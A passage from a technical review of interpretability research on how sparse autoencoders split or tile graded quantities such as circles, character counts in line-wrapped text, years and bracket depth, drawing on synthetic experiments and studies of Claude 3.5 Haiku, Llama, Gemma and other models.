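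Because the contribution of each shape to each vector is known, Bhalla and colleagues could directly measure how well an SAE captured each shape. They picked a few latents whose decoder vectors best fitted one shape, discarded all other activations and calculated how much of the shape's variance the remaining ones reconstructed. If just two latents reconstruct nearly all of a circle's variance, the SAE has captured it. They also counted how many latents fired regularly on each shape and measured how widely the points that activated each latent were scattered over it.

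How the SAEs represented each shape depended on k, the number of latents active per input. At the lowest values, the SAE spread each shape over unrelated groups of latents. At intermediate values, a compact set of latents spanned it. At high values, many redundant latents fired on every point and individual latents became less specific. This fits the expectation that a small k favours splitting, but a large k doesn't produce a compact code either. A TopK SAE always activates k latents, so when k is larger than necessary, it can use several latents where one would do.

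The exact best budget is less certain. The capture score peaked near k = 4, but four shapes were present at once, so a budget of four leaves only one latent for each. The shapes span about 2.6 dimensions on average, so capturing four of them exactly would take around ten active latents. In an appendix to the paper, latents group most cleanly by shape at k between about 8 and 16, which is closer to ten. Only one of the nine budgets, k = 3, is below 4, so there is little evidence for the low end of the range.

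The count of latents could also be misleading, because it includes only those that fire on at least 10 per cent of a shape's points. If more than ten latents tiled a circle evenly without overlapping, each would fire on less than 10 per cent of the points and the count would be zero. This could well have happened, since an even split of 512 latents among 48 shapes would give each shape about 11.

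The capture score has the opposite problem and can miss a compact code. With non-negative activations, two latents at right angles reconstruct only half the variance of a centred circle, because neither can represent points in its negative direction. The four-latent basis that Michaud and colleagues found would therefore score 0.5 with two latents. Allowing four might not help, because the selection procedure removes each chosen direction before looking for the next. Once it has picked one latent, the latent pointing the opposite way appears to add nothing.

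### The same tests on Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues then applied the capture test to a real model. They trained five types of SAE, including L1, JumpReLU and TopK, on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Each SAE had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and they kept those that reconstructed more than 85 per cent of the variance. Their prompts changed one variable at a time, such as the age in "They are {age} years old". Other prompts varied the temperature, year, day of the week or colour.

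None of this produced compact capture. As they allowed more latents, the reconstruction of each quantity kept improving and levelled off only well past the number of dimensions the quantity occupied. They place these SAEs in the dilution regime. The bias in the capture score probably accounts for some of the excess, but not for the tuning curves, which show directly that many latents respond to only part of a quantity's range.

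For years, most of the SAEs had latents for the last digit, which became active once every ten years, as well as latents that carried information about the decade. A last-digit latent still covers a restricted set of values, but they don't form one continuous range. Bhalla and colleagues describe the curve for years as a helix. If each turn spans ten years, two years a decade apart can lie close together on it.

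Temperature looks more like the battery example. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of the study by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind it, shows one latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end of the temperature curve and one for extreme heat at the other. Bhalla and colleagues list the shape of the temperature data as a line. For a straight line that misses the origin, the L1 calculation predicted such a pair, with one latent "nearly empty" and the other "nearly full". But two labels are not enough to test that prediction, and the SAE may have other latents for mild weather.

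They also compared SAEs with one another. Individual latents from different SAEs matched poorly, but when they compared only the points of a single quantity, each SAE's set of activations gave similar coordinates for it. The boundaries between latents' ranges therefore seem to depend partly on chance during training, while the order and spacing of the values come from the model.

Goodfire's summary describes dilution as lying between shattering and capture, and so does the paper when it discusses Llama. In the synthetic experiment, however, dilution appeared at high k, and capture lay between it and shattering. This makes it hard to say whether a larger or smaller budget would bring the Llama SAEs closer to capture. They had budgets of 64, 128 or 256 active latents, but the synthetic results depend on the ratio of the budget to the number of features in a typical activation, and nobody knows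 that number for Llama.

### Splitting a cloud of points

SAEs trained on synthetic data can also split a yes-or-no variable into many latents. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". One variable the model represents is whether the repeated name came first or second. The paper's SAEs often split it among ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small subset of the sentences, and these subsets mostly didn't overlap and had no clear meaning.

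To test whether overfitting caused the splitting, Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs with different random seeds and on different datasets. The latents for name order resembled each other more than chance would explain, which suggests that overfitting wasn't the only cause. They then looked for the same behaviour in synthetic data, using points drawn from two Gaussian distributions in 100 dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The centres lay on opposite sides of the origin, each 2 units from it. Ideally, an SAE would learn two latents, one for each distribution.

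An SAE with only two latents learned approximately that solution when λ was between 1 and 3. With a larger λ, its latents often stopped firing, and with a smaller one, both fired on almost every point. To study wider SAEs, Makelov and colleagues first built one with 1,000 latents without training it. They drew its encoder vectors at random from a scaled copy of the data and used the same directions for the decoder. After they tuned the scale for each λ, this SAE had a lower loss than the best two-latent solution. They estimated the loss for unlimited data, so more training examples wouldn't reverse the result. They then trained wide SAEs, which reliably ended up with many active latents at every λ they tried.

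Two latents do so badly because the points are scattered widely around their centres. The centre of a cloud is 2 units from the origin, but in 100 dimensions a typical point is about 10 units from its own centre. The mean squared length of a point is 104, and latents along the line between the two centres can account for only 5 of that. The remaining 99 comes from scatter around the centres, and each additional latent can reconstruct a little of it.

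That spread differs from a graded variable because the points of a Gaussian cloud vary independently in 100 directions. There is no single quantity to plot a tuning curve against, and no useful sense in which one latent lies between two others. The clouds are closest in shape to the hollow spheres of Michaud and colleagues. In 100 dimensions, nearly all the points are between 8 and 12 units from the origin, so they differ much more in direction than in length. The experiment still shows that an SAE can split a binary property because of unrelated variation around it. A researcher who finds several latents for one property therefore needs to check that their ranges follow some order before calling them a tiling.

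### The missing experiment and the limits of planted data

The simplest test would vary only the intensity along a single ray, give the SAE plenty of spare latents and check whether it divided the range among them. No such experiment seems to have been published, so the claim that splitting a straight ray has no advantage for an SAE rests mainly on calculation.

Some experiments come close to testing this. Bhalla and colleagues used a mixture that includes line segments, but each segment runs through the origin and so consists of two opposite rays, and they discuss the segments only as part of the mixture. The thick shells offer indirect support. If the SAEs learned a basis, each latent represented a whole range of amounts along its axis, and adding latents to divide that range didn't lower the loss. But we can't tell from the loss curves whether spare latents became duplicates.

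Other researchers have built synthetic data containing many features of varying intensity, for different purposes. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced a large benchmark in which features overlap, occur together and form hierarchies. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes the data as containing 16,384 fixed directions, with each feature's intensity varying from one occurrence to the next. One of the benchmark's main scores is computed by matching each latent to the feature it correlates with best, then checking whether the two are active on the same inputs.

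A split would lower this score, but it couldn't be identified from the score alone. If two latents each covered half the occurrences of a feature, one the weak half and one the strong half, each would have perfect precision and a recall of 0.5, for a combined score of 0.67. A latent that missed half the occurrences at random, or because of absorption, would get the same score. The data needed to tell whether a split occurred already exist, but someone would have to plot each latent's activation against the planted intensity.

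*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses graded rays. Its data has 100 rays in 50 dimensions, with five active at a time and intensities of at least 0.5. The default SAE has 100 latents, so splitting one ray would leave too few for the others. This setup suits a study of latents that stop firing, but a test of splitting needs spare latents.

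SAEs can fail for reasons unrelated to ranges, even when the planted features are straight directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) planted 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct L0 target. When every feature was equally common, three types of SAE, including JumpReLU, explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the planted directions. TopK recovered nearly all of them. When some features were more common than others, every type found only the most frequent ones. Good reconstruction of a planted variable therefore doesn't show that an SAE's latents correspond to that variable, and a result for one type of SAE may not hold for another.

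Chanin and Garriga-Alonso go further and argue that most synthetic experiments on SAEs are too small and unrealistic to be meaningful. That seems right for the question of how often tiling happens, because a lone circle in a plane has no competing features, noise or rare values, and its SAE has nothing else to represent. But a small experiment can still show what is possible. The tiled circle shows that an ordinary L1 penalty can split a variable without language data, and the thick shell shows that the same training recipe stops doing so when one property of the data changes.

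Neither experiment shows which kind of data a language model produces. Researchers have to measure in the model itself whether the vectors for a count or a date have nearly constant length, whether the curve they trace surrounds the origin or its points share a common component, and how many other features are active at the same time.

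## Counts, positions and other quantities in trained models

The number of characters in a line of text is the quantity that researchers have studied most closely in a real model. Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width, so a language model that continues such a text has to predict where each line ends. Its input consists of tokens, which are words or word fragments coded as numbers, and these codes don't show how many characters each token has. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, tracks the character count despite this.

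### Ten latents for one count

The researchers needed text with a known character count at every token, meaning the number of characters since the last line break, including the token's own. They took a varied collection of prose, removed all the line breaks and inserted new ones at the last word boundary before a fixed width, repeating this for widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. Haiku adapted to all these widths and predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

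Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that covers several layers of a model at once. It had 10 million latents. The first sign of tiling came from a single prompt, in which the current line has 42 characters and the next word is "aluminum". Two of the latents active at that point seemed to fire over overlapping ranges, one at character counts of 35 to 55 and the other at 45 to 65. To find more, they calculated each latent's mean activation at every count and picked out the latents with smooth curves and large differences between counts. They found ten latents, each active over its own range, although a single latent whose activation rose steadily with the count would also have passed this test. The ranges get wider as the count rises, and they overlap, so two latents are active for most counts.

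Probes trained to recognise each count separately also show the widening, so it isn't just a product of the crosscoder. Training the dictionary may add to it, though. By the spacing rule described earlier, latents should be densest where values are most common, and low counts are more common than high ones because every line that reaches a high count has already passed through the low ones.

### Why a straight readout can fit a curve

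A linear probe is a weighted sum of the entries of an activation vector, plus a constant, with weights chosen to predict a known quantity. After Haiku's first layers, a linear probe predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, accounting for 98.5 per cent of the variance in the count. This close fit does not establish that the model keeps the count on a straight line.

But the probe only measures how far each vector extends in one direction, so the path can curve a great deal in others as long as it advances steadily in that one. If a model placed its counts evenly along a half-circle, from (1, 0) through (0, 1) to (−1, 0), the best linear prediction of the angle would use only the horizontal coordinate and have an R² of 96/π⁴, or about 0.986. (This calculation isn't from the paper.) A half-circle would therefore score almost exactly the same as Haiku's activations.

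Principal component analysis (PCA) is a better test of straightness. It finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Points on a straight line would have all their variance in the first component, even if the line missed the origin. On the half-circle, the first component would hold 84 per cent. For the character count, it took six components to reach 95 per cent. In the first three, the averages form a curve that looks like a helix, and in the next three they form a more complicated twisting curve.

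When Gurnee and colleagues reconstructed the activations from the ten latents alone, the averages stayed close to the original curve, with slight kinks near the decoder vectors. Each latent represents one point on the curve, and mixtures of two or three neighbouring latents represent the points in between.

Some of the difference between the averages for high and low counts could come from line width, since a count of 120 can only occur in text with wide lines. PCA also can't show whether the model uses the curve. Two interventions give better evidence on both points.

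In the first experiment, Gurnee and colleagues set the top components to zero at one early layer and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions. Zeroing the top components made Haiku's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break.

In the second, they changed the count in the "aluminum" prompt. At three adjacent early layers, they subtracted the average vector for the true count of 42 and added the average for another count, adjusting the previous token to match. Lines in this prompt are at most 50 characters wide, and the space, the word and its full stop take ten, so "aluminum" doesn't fit after 42 characters. Substituting other counts changed whether Haiku predicted a line break, even when they changed only the six-dimensional part of the vector.

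### Why a model might bend a count

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a ray wouldn't work well for this task. The first is that the model has to distinguish neighbouring counts to determine whether a word fits, so each step along the ray must be large enough to stand out from the noise. With 150 equal steps, the vector for the last count would be 150 times as long as the vector for the first. Such a wide range of lengths causes problems in a transformer, the type of network used for language models, partly because its layers rescale activation vectors to a standard length before using them. On a curve, the vectors can have similar lengths and still be far apart.

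The other reason is that the model has to compare the character count with the line width to detect the end of a line. It does this in attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. A head compares two vectors by multiplying them together. If the count and the width were lengths along a ray, the result would depend on their product. A count of 45 in a line of 50 would give 2,250, and a count of 60 in a line of 100 would give 6,000, although the second line has much more room left. If both are positions on a curve, a head can rotate one curve against the other so that the product peaks when the count is slightly below the width. Gurnee and colleagues found several heads that do this, each with a different offset.

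If the vectors do have similar lengths, the character count is more like the hollow circle, which Michaud and colleagues' SAEs tiled, than the thick shell, which they didn't tile. The match isn't exact, because the length of the count's vector also reflects the model's confidence and so varies somewhat.

Representing the count along a curve also takes more dimensions than a straight line would. Perpendicular vectors for all 150 counts would keep them perfectly distinct, but would use 150 dimensions, and the model has many other things to represent. It uses only about six dimensions for the count, so the vectors can't all be perpendicular. This produces a pattern that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing, in which neighbouring counts have similar vectors, counts further apart have a negative cosine similarity, and counts further apart still have a positive one again. The pattern appears in the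 averages, the probes and the latents' decoder vectors.

They explain ringing with a simplified model, in which values lie around a circle and each value's vector should resemble only those of its neighbours. The best approximation in a few dimensions keeps only the slowest waves in this pattern of similarities. If the desired peak is very narrow and five dimensions are available, the similarity between two values separated by an angle δ is

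(1 + 2 cos δ + 2 cos 2δ)/5

This falls from 1 at δ = 0 to zero at 72 degrees, reaches −0.25 at about 104 degrees, and rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. Similar ripples appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, each attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by all the others.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that a rippled curve is the best compromise between using few dimensions and keeping values distinct. This holds for the simplified models. The evidence for Haiku itself is that its curve has the same ripples, and that waves of this kind explain at most 10 per cent less of the curve's variance than the same number of principal components, which explain as much as any set of that many directions could.

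### Straight parts and a curved sum

In Haiku's first layer, each important attention head represents the count along something close to a ray, and only the sum of their outputs is curved. Each head attends to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over more recent tokens. The heads make this switch at different points, so their outputs change mainly over successive stretches of the line. Since these outputs point in different directions, their sum turns as the line gets longer.

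Five of these heads together give an R² of 0.93 for the count, and eleven heads from the first two layers give 0.97. The second-layer heads start from the first layer's estimate and write their own curves, which makes the count more precise.

Whether a quantity is tiled can therefore depend on where in the network researchers train the SAE, though the paper doesn't discuss this. An SAE trained on the output of a single first-layer head would receive a nearly straight path, which ReLU latents can't divide into more than two separate ranges. An SAE trained on the heads' summed output could find ten ranges.

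### Larger dictionaries and other counts

Gurnee and colleagues compared crosscoders of different sizes and found that the latents had very similar ranges in all of them, including the gradual widening. A larger dictionary might have divided the count more finely, since extra latents along a curve keep lowering the loss slightly. They suggest that the start of the line naturally anchors the first latent, and the others follow from there. The result also fits the earlier calculation that the first few latents round a circle give most of the possible reduction in loss.

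Some splitting of another kind did occur. Three latents were active at counts of about 20 to 45. One fired at every line width, one mainly in text with wide lines, and one mainly near the end of the line. The additional latents depended on a second variable as well as the count, and didn't divide the count into narrower ranges.

The same study found families of latents for several related quantities.

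| Quantity | Latents | Arrangement of the values |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the line | A row of overlapping ranges, active on line-break tokens | A strongly curved path |
| Characters left in the line, up to 40 | Latents for different distances from the end | A curve with 92 per cent of its variance in two dimensions |
| Characters in a single token | Overlapping latents for short, medium and long words | Roughly a circle, with a third component that oscillates |
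| Row or column in a table | Latents for particular rows and columns | A rippled curve shaped like the seam of a baseball |

The number of dimensions seems to depend on how many values the model has to distinguish. The model represents the character count, which runs to 150, in about six dimensions, and the number of characters left in a line, which runs to 40, in two. Near the end of the model, where the relevant counts range from 1 to 15, the path is only moderately curved. This is expected from the argument about resolution, and suggests that quantities with few distinguishable values are the most likely to lie close to a straight line.

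The latents for token length are less tidy than the others. Some common tokens don't activate any of them, and Gurnee and colleagues suspect that latents specific to those tokens have partly absorbed the information about length.

### The same count in open models

Anthropic hasn't released Haiku's weights, so outside researchers can't repeat these measurements on it. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the same curve in seven models with public weights. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, fitted linear probes at each layer and applied PCA at the layer where the probe did best. The table's error column, which is not from their study, converts each R² into a typical error, assuming that counts are evenly spread from 0 to 149.

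| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Typical error in characters | Variance in first three components | Line breaks predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.868 | 16 | 93.9% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.852 | 17 | 95.3% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.791 | 20 | 97.1% | – |
| Pythia 160M | 3 | 0.744 | 22 | 95.4% | 36.1% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.724 | 23 | 97.4% | 63.8% |
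| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.491 | 31 | 98.2% | 64–75% (Gemma 3 family) |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 35 | 78.8% | 12–20% (GPT-2 family) |

In the models where the probe worked well, the averages again formed a smooth path in order of count, but the results differed from Haiku's in three ways. The probes were much less accurate, since an R² of 0.985 would leave an error of only about 5 characters on the same scale. The best layer was never one of the first two. The first three components held most of the variance, while the fourth to sixth, which showed a clear twist in Haiku, were usually less regular.

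The choice of text probably accounts for part of the gap in accuracy. Haiku's ranges widen at high counts, which suggests that long lines are harder to measure. About a third of the tokens in text wrapped at 150 characters have a count above 100, compared with about 7 per cent in a mixture of widths from 15 to 150 with equal amounts of text at each width. Differences between the models may explain the rest of the gap. A curve in fewer dimensions has less room to keep neighbouring counts apart, so we would expect lower precision under the resolution argument.

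The table also shows that a low R² is as hard to interpret as a high one. The Gemma 3 models predict line breaks about as well as Pythia 410M or better, yet the probe does poorly on Gemma 3 4B. That model may represent the count along a path that doesn't advance steadily in any one direction, or in some other way that the probe misses. Pythia 160M has a slightly higher R² than Pythia 410M but predicts far fewer breaks. Model size doesn't explain how well a model predicts breaks either. GPT-2 XL, with well over a billion parameters, gets 19.7 per cent of them right, and Sinii and Balagansky think that the amount of wrapped text in the training data matters more.

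For three of the models, they also examined public SAEs: Gemma Scope, Llama Scope, and the SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-2. They ranked latents by how much their mean activation varied with the character count. Among the top 20 for each model, the peaks covered almost the whole range from 0 to 149. One Llama latent peaked near 62, and one Gemma latent near 69. GPT-2's latents were less regular and tended to respond near the ends of the range. Tiling of the character count therefore also occurs in models other than Haiku and in dictionaries other than Anthropic's crosscoder. Automatically generated descriptions of these latents often missed their connection with position, which had to be found from the tuning curves.

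They then tested whether the selected latents covered the whole curve by projecting each average vector onto the space spanned by the latents' decoder vectors. For Llama and Gemma 2, the projected path almost matched the original in the first five components. This is weaker evidence than the reconstruction in the Haiku study because it shows that the decoder vectors point in the right directions, but not that the latents' activations combine them in the right amounts.

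T-Tech's web version of the study also measures how the path turns in the plane of the first two components. It turns by an average of 1.94 degrees per character in Llama and 1.90 in Qwen3 8B. A straight-line fit to the angle gives a full turn every 155 characters or so in Llama, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, close to the line width of 150. The models may have adjusted their helix to the width of the text, but PCA could also produce this match by itself. On many smooth open paths, the first component completes half a wave over the range included in the analysis, and the second completes a full wave. If the two have equal size, the path turns through 270 degrees, or about 1.8 degrees per character over this range. Repeating the fit on text with another line width, but the same range of counts, would help to separate the two explanations.

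A second group, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), also found the Llama curve at layer 5. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, they fitted probes to counts from 20 to 150 in Llama 3.1 8B. The best R² was 0.86, at that layer, and three components accounted for 96.8 per cent of the variance of the averages. Two of the components rotate as the count rises. The third increases almost steadily, which is why a linear probe can succeed on a curved path. Removing all three made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random directions had little or no effect.

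They also tested how much depends on the helix's precise shape. A perfect helix accounted for 69 per cent of the variance of individual tokens in the three dimensions they examined. They trained a small set of additional weights to pull the activations towards the perfect helix, without training on correct line breaks. The fit rose to 93 per cent, and the average error in placing a break fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced the error to 4.6 characters but raised the fit to only 73 per cent.

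However, copying the sharpened helix into the original model only reduced the error from 13.5 to 12.9, so most of the improvement must have come from changes outside those three dimensions. This doesn't contradict the substitution experiment in Haiku, which replaced one count with another and didn't try to make the count more precise. But it suggests that Llama may use more than the three-dimensional helix for this task, so a set of latents that tiled the helix perfectly could still leave out something important.

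Llama 3.1 70B Instruct also appears to represent a count of tokens along a similar curve. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, studied how the model estimates the number of tokens left before a target, such as the end of a sentence of a fixed length. They report that it compares the current position with the goal using the same geometric arrangement that the line-break study found. The model uses this mechanism in several tasks, so the curved representation isn't limited to wrapped text.

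### How the curve forms in training

Unlike these studies, *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (Chaudhari, ICML 2026) shows when the curve appears during training. In a small transformer trained on synthetic text with a fixed line width, the curve emerged fairly suddenly, at about the same time as the model began to predict line breaks accurately.

Removing the dimensions that contain the count had no effect early in training, but it damaged the model's predictions more and more as the curve took shape. The change in the weights looked like an escape from a saddle point, where the loss is nearly flat but slopes downwards in a few directions. During the transition, the attention weights changed in only a few directions, and the loss briefly curved downwards along one of them. Starting from smaller initial weights delayed the transition.

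This model developed a curve simply by learning the task. That matters for tiling because an SAE trained on the model would find a bent quantity that already existed. But the result comes from a small model with one line width, so it doesn't show that the curve forms as suddenly in a large model, where many other tasks compete for the same dimensions.

### Positions on one direction

Some other positions seem to lie along a single direction. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined the Gemma Scope latents for Gemma 2 2B that fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens. Some of these dense latents track the distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. The sentence and paragraph latents are mostly in the first ten layers, while those for the whole text occur throughout the model.

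Dense latents seem to come from the model rather than from a fault in SAE training. Sun and colleagues removed the directions used by the dense latents from the activations at one layer and trained a new SAE on what remained. It learned very few dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents still appeared.

Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder vectors and nearly opposite decoder vectors. Sun and colleagues scored pairs by multiplying the cosine similarity of their encoder vectors by that of their decoder vectors, so an opposite pair scores near 1. Most latents that fire on more than 30 per cent of tokens score above 0.9 with another latent. The two latents in such a pair together cover a line, one on each side of a midpoint.

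A simple explanation for these opposite pairs is that a latent can't subtract its decoder vector, so a quantity that varies in both directions around the SAE's offset needs two latents, whether the SAE is trained with an L1 penalty, an L0 penalty or TopK. This also looks like the one case in which L1 rewards splitting a ray, but the saving in L1 can't be the reason for the pairs here, because Gemma Scope uses an L0 penalty and Sun and colleagues also found opposite pairs in TopK SAEs.

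Sun and colleagues didn't observe pairs of nearly identical latents. This counts against redundant copies of a direction and against the cumulative code, but it doesn't rule out every way of splitting a ray. A latent that covers only small amounts has to switch off as the amount rises, so its encoder would point opposite to the encoder of the latent for large amounts, even though the two would have the same decoder vector. The pair's score would be strongly negative, so a search for high scores would miss it.

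Their evidence that the positions lie on straight lines is also incomplete. To find position latents, they measured how far each activation vector extends along a latent's decoder vector, then computed Spearman's rank correlation between that value and the distance from the nearest preceding boundary. This correlation is 1 if the two always rise together and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. They counted a latent as a position latent if its correlation was above 0.4 or below −0.4. A curve can pass this test as easily as it can satisfy a linear probe. On the half-circle, the horizontal coordinate falls steadily as the angle rises, so the rank correlation is exactly −1. The results suggest a straight direction, but a PCA of the average vectors at each distance would be a much better test.

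If the lines are straight, the argument about resolution could explain why. Predicting a full stop requires only a rough estimate of the sentence's length so far, but an error of a few characters can put a line break in the wrong place. The paragraph latents also measure something different from the character count, because they don't respond to line breaks added only for formatting.

The evidence is mixed on whether models represent a token's position in the whole text along a line or a curve. The dense latents in Gemma 2 2B suggest a line. But GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the activations, and Gurnee and colleagues note that earlier researchers found a rippled spiral in those vectors, with ringing in their similarities. The shape needn't be the same in both models, because Gemma 2 has no learned position vectors and has to represent absolute position some other way.

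### Brackets, numbers and dates

*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) looks for tiling in four other ordered quantities: the depth of nested brackets, indentation, position in a table and the size of a number. It covers Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B.

Bracket depth gives the clearest result. At layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B, more than two thirds of the most relevant latents respond selectively to depth. One fires only outside all brackets, one fires more strongly as depth increases, and others peak at particular depths. In Gemma 2 9B, between a third and a half of the top latents respond to particular depths. A dictionary can therefore combine a graded code and tiling for the same quantity.

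In the middle and late layers, the first principal component accounts for more than 90 per cent of the variance in the representation of bracket depth. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* describes this as a replication of the curved character count, but the path for bracket depth is much closer to a straight line than Haiku's curve. It could still be slightly curved, since a 120-degree arc would have about 93 per cent of its variance in one component. A gentle curve would also explain why some latents peak at intermediate depths, which ReLU and JumpReLU latents can't do on a straight path.

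The results for the size of a number are much less orderly. Describing it takes four or five components, the first of which explains only 40 to 62 per cent of the variance, and the values don't follow a clear order. The latents' tuning curves are also erratic. One proposed explanation is that models compress large numbers, as a logarithmic scale does, which makes neighbouring values harder to separate.

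Some latents may also look erratic when plotted against number size because they respond to digits. Todd and colleagues describe how Llama 3.1 8B adds numbers using circles on which values repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, and Bhalla and colleagues found latents for the last digit of a year. A latent for numbers ending in 7 would follow a simple rule, but a tuning curve against size alone would obscure it. On this view, the model would represent number size on several curves at once.

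According to *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, latents tile a quantity neatly when the model can compute it from the token itself, but not when it has to combine information from many positions. Haiku's character count is an exception, because its latents form one of the clearest tilings found so far even though the model has to add up the lengths of all the tokens since the last line break. How often and how precisely a model needs the quantity may matter more than where the information comes from.

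Most of the evidence on dates and years is about geometry. Gurnee and colleagues reproduce plots by Modell and colleagues in which colours ordered by hue, the days of the year and the years of the twentieth century all follow a rippled curve like a baseball seam. The years also show the widening seen in the character count. This geometry and the tuning curves for years in Llama make the year a fairly well-supported case of a tiled curve. Temperature, the main physical quantity with comparable evidence, lies closer to a line.

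Networks can also store a quantity in both the length and the direction of a vector. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) finds that a recurrent network that reads words one sound at a time marks each sound's position by both shrinking and rotating the sound's vector. A description with both effects fits the network better than one with shrinking alone, and needs fewer parameters. The rotation alone could lead an SAE to use several latents for position.

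## Detecting a split variable

In the studies of character counts and years, researchers started with a quantity they could measure and then looked for latents that tracked it. Someone with a dictionary of 30,000 latents often has to start from the latents and look for a quantity that nobody has thought of yet. The easiest first step is to compare the decoder vectors, because this requires only the SAE's weights.

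### Surveys of decoder vectors

When many latents tile a short curve, the decoder vectors of neighbouring latents point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1. Michaud and colleagues looked for this in trained SAEs by finding each latent's nearest neighbour, meaning the other latent with the most similar decoder vector.

They began with Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The decoder vectors in these SAEs were far more similar to their nearest neighbours than random vectors would be. Activation vectors in this model have 2,304 entries, and among 262,000 random decoder vectors of that size, a typical nearest neighbour would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. But very close neighbours were rare. In some of the SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97.

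Michaud and colleagues examined these latents in one SAE with 262,000 latents. In every case the nearest neighbour was dead: it never fired on a dataset of more than 250 million tokens. A dead latent covers no range of values, so these pairs can't be part of a tiling. Many of the live latents fired on single digits or single letters. Michaud and colleagues can't explain this but wonder whether the SAE started to tile some manifold during training until two latents got too close and one died, which would have lowered the L0 penalty. Copies of the SAE saved during training would show whether the dead latents once fired on ranges of their own.

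They also trained an SAE with an L1 penalty on InceptionV1, an image recognition network. A meaningful fraction of its 7,680 latents had a very close neighbour. These could be duplicates, since L1 does little to discourage them. An L0 penalty does discourage duplicates that fire together. However, the surveys also used different networks and kinds of data, so they don't show that the penalty caused the difference.

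A search for neighbours with cosine similarity above 0.97 also misses all but the finest tilings. On a circle, neighbours must be less than about 14 degrees apart to pass that threshold, which takes at least 26 evenly spaced latents. The 24-latent circle that Michaud and colleagues trained would fall just short, at 0.966, if its spacing were even. Haiku's ten latents for the character count are probably much further apart. The Gemma Scope survey is therefore evidence against very fine tiling but not against coarse tiling. SAEs for Gemma 2 2B do contain coarse tilings, such as the latents for bracket depth.

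### What else makes decoder vectors similar

Lowering the threshold would catch coarser tilings, but it would also catch pairs of latents that have nothing to do with a graded variable.

Absorption raises the similarity between a specific latent and a general one because the specific latent's decoder vector takes in part of the general latent's direction. In Chanin and colleagues' "short" example, the cosine is about 0.2 if the rest of the specific latent's vector is perpendicular to the general latent's. If a specific latent contained the general direction and its own in equal amounts, the cosine would be 0.71. Splitting by topic has a similar effect. Latents for algebra and geometry might share a component for mathematics. If that component were twice as long as the part specific to each topic, the two latents would have a cosine of 0.8, the same as two neighbours 37 degrees apart on a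 tiled circle.

Conversely, latents on the same curve can have very different decoder vectors. Latents for opposite points of a circle have a cosine of −1, and some pairs of distant counts in Haiku's character count also have a negative cosine because of ringing. In compact capture, the latents that span a curve may be nearly perpendicular.

The next table compares how each arrangement should look. The last three columns show why a researcher needs the latents' activations as well as their decoder vectors.

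| Arrangement | Decoder cosine | Firing on the same inputs | Tuning curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | Close to 1 | Nearly always | The same shape over the same range |
| A live latent and a dead one | Can be close to 1 | Never | Only one curve |
| Absorption | Raised | Rarely, where the specific latent applies | A broad curve with gaps, and a narrow one in a gap |
| Splitting by topic | Raised by the shared component | Rarely | Similar ranges, but in different texts |
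| A tiled curve | High for neighbours, low or negative for distant latents | Mostly neighbours | A row of hills |
| A ray split into ranges | 1 | Only near the boundaries, if at all | Separate ranges in order |

Engels and colleagues grouped distant latents by linking neighbours into chains. In the simpler version of their method, they connected any two latents whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above a threshold, and treated each connected set as a cluster. With a threshold of 0.7, eight latents spaced evenly around a circle would form a single cluster, even though opposite latents have a cosine of −1. They argued that an SAE large enough to reconstruct a two-dimensional feature is likely to learn many latents in the feature's plane, because the sparsity penalty discourages using the same two latents for every point. However, a few intermediate latents can also link two unrelated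 features into one cluster.

They then reconstructed the activations from one cluster at a time and tested the shape of the points in planes of neighbouring principal components. One test checks whether a rotation can make the two coordinates statistically independent, which would mean the plane just contains two unrelated features. The other measures the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line, because a high share suggests separate features that don't occur together. A circle should show neither sign of separate features, since no rotation makes its coordinates independent and few of its points fit in such a band.

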